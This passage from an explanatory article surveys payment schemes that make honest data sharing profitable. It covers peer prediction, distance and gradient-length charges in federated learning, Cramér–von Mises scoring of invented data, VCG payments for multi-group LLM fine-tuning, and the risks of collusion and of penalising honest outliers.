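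The data-sharing contract is also more vulnerable to pairs than to single firms. In the Expedia tests, when two firms hid records at the same time, one of them could gain up to 1.4 percent, about 37 times the most a firm could gain alone.

The median of a single number is group strategyproof, assuming that group members can't compensate each other. If the firm at 16 pays one of the firms at 10 to report 16, the reports become 10, 16 and 16, and the median rises to 16. A UBS trader tried to influence other banks' LIBOR reports in a similar way. The firm at 16 could also move the median alone if it can open two more accounts and report 16 from each. The reports would then be 10, 10, 16, 16 and 16, and the median would again be 16.

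## Can payments make honest data the profitable choice?

Payments can make honesty the most profitable choice if clients have similar data and the operator knows roughly how much they could gain by lying. When clients differ a lot, honest clients with unusual data have to pay too. The evidence for shared models comes from proofs and simulations rather than from real payments.

### Charging for distance

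The operator can charge each client for the distance between its report and everyone else's, then give the money to the other clients. Suppose the three firms that share the mean of their reports have true values of 10, 10 and 16, and each loses $1 for every unit of squared error in the shared forecast. The operator charges each firm two thirds of a dollar times the squared distance between its report and the mean, and splits that charge equally between the other two firms.

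The table shows the costs of the firm at 16 if the others are honest.

| Its report | Mean | Loss from forecast error | Net payment | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 11.33 | $21.78 | $3.56 | $25.33 |
| 16 (honest) | 12 | $16.00 | $8.00 | $24.00 |
| 20 | 13.33 | $7.11 | $22.22 | $29.33 |
| 28 | 16 | $0 | $72.00 | $72.00 |

Without the charge, the firm would report 28 and save $16. The charge means that this false report adds $64 to the firm's payments, so reporting honestly is cheaper. Reporting honestly is also best for the firms at 10, which receive $4 each.

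The firm at 16 pays $8 every time because its true value differs from the others'. If all three firms had the same true value and their reports differed only by chance, each would sometimes pay and sometimes receive money, and its payments would average zero.

This approach comes from peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for ratings that nobody can check. Suppose a user who likes a chatbot's answer has an 80 percent chance of being matched with someone else who likes it, while a user who dislikes the answer has only a 30 percent chance of being matched with someone who likes it. The operator treats a thumbs-up as a forecast of 0.8 and a thumbs-down as a forecast of 0.3. It then fines the user the squared difference between that forecast and the matched user's rating, which counts as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

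If the other user is honest, someone who liked the answer expects a fine of 0.16 for a thumbs-up and 0.41 for a thumbs-down. Someone who disliked it expects 0.46 for a thumbs-up and 0.21 for a thumbs-down. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that such a scheme works only if a person's opinion helps predict other people's. The original version also assumes that everyone, including the operator, starts from the same beliefs about the probabilities.

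### Competitors who add noise

Dorner and colleagues use the distance charge against firms that add noise to their updates to harm rivals. Firm i pays

C‖mᵢ − m̄‖² − (the average of C‖mⱼ − m̄‖² over the other firms),

where mᵢ is its update, m̄ is the mean of all the updates and C is the rate of the charge. In the game where N firms all estimate the same number, honesty is a Nash equilibrium if

C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1).

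With ten firms, the payment rate C must be above 1/80 to make adding noise unprofitable. If one firm adds noise with a variance of 1, its rivals' squared error rises by 0.01 and its own expected payment rises by 0.8C. These two increases are equal at C = 1/80, and at any higher rate the noise costs the firm more than it gains.

When everyone is honest, expected payments are zero, because the proof assumes that no firm can predict whether its data will be unusual. It also assumes that firms value money on the same scale as accuracy and harm to rivals. The guarantee is weaker for training over many rounds. Doubling the charge halves the limit on how much noise a firm would want to add, but no charge guarantees that the firm will add none. The proof for many rounds covers only random noise at levels chosen in advance and a loss function with a single lowest point.

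Dorner and colleagues also propose an alternative for clients that can't exchange money. The server sends firm i a noisier answer the further its update was from the mean:

m̄ + √C × ‖mᵢ − m̄‖ × (random noise with variance 1).

A firm whose update is 4 away from the mean therefore gets an extra expected squared error of 16C. Honest firms get some noise too, since their updates rarely match the mean exactly.

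The original proof for this alternative had a gap, which Dorner and colleagues discovered while using a language model to translate their results for the proof checker Lean. A firm that ignored the server's answer could send unlimited noise and ruin its rivals' estimates without harming itself. The corrected guarantee assumes that every firm relies on the shared estimate at least a little, because the threat of a worse model can't deter a firm that never planned to use it.

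The payments were tested in simulations with FeMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by 3,597 people, and with tweets that a model had to classify by sentiment. Each round used three randomly chosen writers. A third of the writers added noise to damage the shared model. Once C was high enough, these writers did best by adding almost no noise.

Honest writers' payments differed between the two datasets. On FeMNIST, strong noise raised the model's loss by 0.042. At a rate four times what was needed to make that noise unprofitable, 90 percent of honest writers paid less than 0.006 over the whole of training. On the tweets, strong noise raised the loss by 0.079, and the charge had to be higher. At the highest rate tested, 90 percent of honest writers paid less than 0.034, a limit equal to more than 40 percent of the increase in loss.

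Replacing the mean with a median didn't remove the incentive to add noise on FeMNIST, because the noisy writers could do as much damage by adding more noise. The payments still worked when Dorner and colleagues combined them with the median.

### Clients who want different models

Clients with different data may honestly send updates that point in different directions, and a distance charge would penalise them for it. Chakarov and colleagues instead charge clients for the length of their updates. In round t, client i pays

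Cₜ × (‖mᵢ‖² − the average of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other clients).

The payments add up to zero in every round, so the operator makes no profit from them.

In the earlier example of four clients who train a single number x, honest training settles at x = 5/4. The clients' gradients there are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. With Cₜ = 1, client 1 receives 1.33 if it honestly reports its gradient of 2.5, but pays 48.67 if it triples the gradient to 7.5. Client 3 pays 17.33 even when it is honest, because its loss is steeper there than any other client's.

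Chakarov and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, a client's best update differs from its honest one by no more than about ε. The operator can choose ε, but Cₜ has to be proportional to 1/(Nε), so a stricter guarantee needs a higher charge. An honest client's payment in one round is then at most about

Cₜ × (2ζ² + ρ²).

Here ζ² limits how much the squared length of a client's true gradient can differ from that of the average gradient, and ρ² limits how much clients can differ in the noisiness of their gradients. If ζ and ρ both double, the limit on payments quadruples. To bring it back down, the operator would have to cut Cₜ to a quarter of its value, which makes ε four times as large. Greater variation among clients therefore means either higher payments for honest clients or more room for dishonest ones. Adding clients helps if they are no more varied than the existing ones,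 because Cₜ falls as N rises.

The guarantee covers clients that lengthen their updates or add noise, but not clients that shorten them. In the example, client 3 could cut its payment from 17.33 to 2.15 by halving its gradient. A client that sent an update of zero would even receive money. The operator would need another way to stop this, such as running the training software itself.

In the experiments with three large clients, one of which amplified its gradients, a high enough charge made amplification unprofitable on handwriting and Shakespeare's text. On tweets, amplification offered little gain, and the charge removed it. The payments also worked with the coordinate-wise median and with FedAvg, a common method in which clients take several training steps before sending an update.

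### Catching invented data

If an operator compares only averages, a contributor can invent data with the right average. For example, the datasets 0, 0, 20, 20 and 10, 10, 10, 10 both average 10. The *Cramér–von Mises test* compares whole distributions, using the share of each dataset at or below various values. Half of the first dataset is at or below 5, but none of the second is.

Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, turn this test into a way of scoring contributors:

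1. The operator sets aside one item, T, from the other contributors' data.
2. It divides the rest of their data into two sets and adds the contributor's data to the first.
3. It works out what share of each set is at or below T.
4. The contributor's penalty is the squared difference between the two shares.

For text or images, a neural network first turns each item into several hundred numbers, and the operator averages the penalty over them.

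If everyone else is honest and all the data come from the same distribution, lying can lower a contributor's expected penalty by at most

¼ × (1/a + 1/b),

where a and b are the sizes of the two sets when the contributor is honest. With 1,000 items in each, that is 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version makes honesty exactly the best choice, but the operator has to know in advance how likely each possible distribution is.

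In one test, 20 contributors each had 2,500 questions from a reading-comprehension dataset. One contributor doubled their submission by adding questions generated by a small Llama model, and their average penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. In a similar test, adding AI-generated flower images to an equal number of real photographs, about 1,000, raised the penalty from 0.0002 to 0.0032.

Comparing the means also caught the fakes in both tests, but it failed in a simulation with yes-or-no data, where contributors could lower their penalty by adding invented answers. This may be because the invented answers pulled extreme results towards the middle. For example, a contributor with four yeses out of four has a mean of 1. Adding two fake yeses and two fake noes lowers it to 0.75, which is probably closer to everyone else's.

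### Paying people to collect data

Someone who sells data may also be tempted to collect less than he promised. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, design a market in which a broker buys measurements and sells them to people who want to estimate an average. The broker asks the cheapest contributor to collect all the measurements except one and the second cheapest to collect that one, as a check. It then reduces contributor i's payment by

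(cᵢNᵢ²/σ²) × (the difference between the two contributors' means)²,

where cᵢ is the cost of a measurement, Nᵢ is the number the broker asked for and σ² is the variance of the measurements. A fixed bonus offsets the reduction that an honest contributor should expect.

Suppose the main contributor should collect 99 measurements at $1 each. If he collects only 50 and makes up the other 49 without changing the mean, he saves $49. But his mean is less accurate, so he loses an extra $97 on average. Honest work is therefore more profitable for him, if the other contributor is honest too.

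However, one measurement is a very noisy check. When I apply the formula to this example, the payment for $99 worth of work has a standard deviation of about $14,000.

The contributor would sometimes owe the broker thousands of dollars even after doing honest work. Splitting the work evenly makes payments vary less, but it costs more if one contributor is cheaper than the other.

Chen and colleagues also prove that no scheme can make honest collection a contributor's best choice regardless of what the others do. If nobody else collects real data, a contributor can invent data for free, and the broker has nothing to check it against. Their market requires the broker to know everyone's costs, the variance of the measurements and how much buyers value accuracy.

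### Charging for the harm to others

A *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment* charges each client for the loss its participation causes the others. Without the firm at 16, the shared forecast would be 10 and the other two firms would have no error. The firm's honest report moves the forecast to 12 and costs them $4 each, so its VCG payment is $8. If it reported 28, it would cost them $36 each and pay $72. These are the same payments as in the first table, where the rate of two thirds of a dollar was chosen to match the harm.

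Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this to groups that share the cost of fine-tuning a language model, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which scores any answer by how much the group likes it. The operator trains the model to maximise the groups' total value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Group i then pays

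(the best total the others could get without group i) − (the others' total under the final model),

where both totals include the penalty. Honesty is then the best choice whatever the other groups report.

To calculate the first total, the operator has to train another model without group i. With ten groups, it would need eleven training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The operator could use versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the operator paying some groups.

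Experiments on Llama-2 7B tested the payments with two groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones, then repeated the test with summaries. Without payments, a group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. With payments, honesty was the best choice in every case tested. But the experiments covered only these two kinds of lie, and the final model was chosen from a limited set of blends instead of being trained from scratch.

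To compute VCG payments, the operator needs to know how much each group values every possible model, in units comparable with money, and has to find the model with the highest total value. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) rejects standard VCG for its own setting because finding the exact best language model is computationally intractable.

People can also find it easier to compare two options than to put a price on them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) estimates people's costs from such comparisons and calculates the payments from the estimates. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons, so halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. The paper uses the example of households that shift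 their electricity use, and it assumes that costs are a weighted sum of known features. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) designs VCG-inspired charges for feedback on language models and also assumes a specific model of people's preferences.

### Agreeing on a lie

Clients can defeat a comparison with their peers by all telling the same lie. In the chatbot example, if everyone gives every answer a thumbs-up, each user is fined only 0.04, compared with an expected 0.16 or 0.21 when everyone is honest. Anyone who then gave an honest thumbs-down would pay 0.49.

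Dorner and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which human raters settled on dishonest strategies even though honesty was also an equilibrium. But they argue that firms in their own scheme would find it hard to coordinate on dishonesty and would have little reason to try, since the dishonest equilibria give them less in total. That seems plausible for a hundred firms that don't know each other, but less plausible if there are only three firms and they know each other.

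Suppose the two firms at 10 agree to report 7. The mean falls to 10, so they have no forecast error, and they receive $9 each instead of $4. The firm at 16 still reports honestly, but it pays $18 instead of $8 and its forecast is worse. Either of the colluding firms could gain another $3 by secretly reporting 10, so they would have to trust each other. Dorner and colleagues expect their scheme to resist small groups but acknowledge that a group large enough to move the mean would lower its own penalties.

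An operator can score clients against data it already trusts. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) describes two earlier schemes of this kind. Clients can't shift the standard by coordinating false data, but the operator needs trusted data that represent all of them. For example, if the trusted data included no children's X-rays, a children's hospital would look suspicious even if its data were honest.

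### Honest outliers and hidden stakes

Dorner and colleagues warn that clients who expect their data to be unusual may refuse to join, even though the model may need their data most. They recommend keeping charges as low as possible and using them only where clients' data plausibly come from the same distribution. An operator could also compare children's hospitals only with each other, but smaller groups make collusion easier.

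Low charges won't deter a client with a lot to gain elsewhere. Suppose the firm at 16 has contracts that make each unit of squared error cost it $100 instead of $1. Under the original charge, its best report is about 27.7, almost the same as with no charge at all. If the operator multiplied the charge by 100, honesty would again be best for this firm, at a price of $800 each time. But a firm with the same true value and ordinary stakes would then report about 10.1 to avoid the charge. A charge that is too high produces false agreement instead of honest data, so the operator would need to know which clients have large outside stakes.

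### Who would accept the payments?

Few people would rate a chatbot's answers if they could be fined for an unpopular opinion. Dorner and colleagues think their scheme should apply only to firms. For individuals, an operator could replace the fines with bonuses of varying size. Clinton and colleagues show how a buyer of data with a fixed budget can do this without contributors ever owing money. But bonuses cost the operator more, and a few cents wouldn't stop a seller who wants a chatbot to recommend his product.

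*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees that honesty pays best concern average scores and assume that people value each extra point equally. Someone who needs a certain score to earn a bonus may prefer a dishonest strategy with a lower average but a better chance of reaching that score. The paper proposes a rule for questions with two possible answers under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score.

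Groups of firms are the most realistic users of these payment schemes, since they can sign contracts and absorb occasional losses. Chen and colleagues list existing data marketplaces in fields such as advertising, insurance and freight, but say that most research on such markets assumes honest contributors. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction without payments to evaluate and train language models, scoring each model's answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answers.
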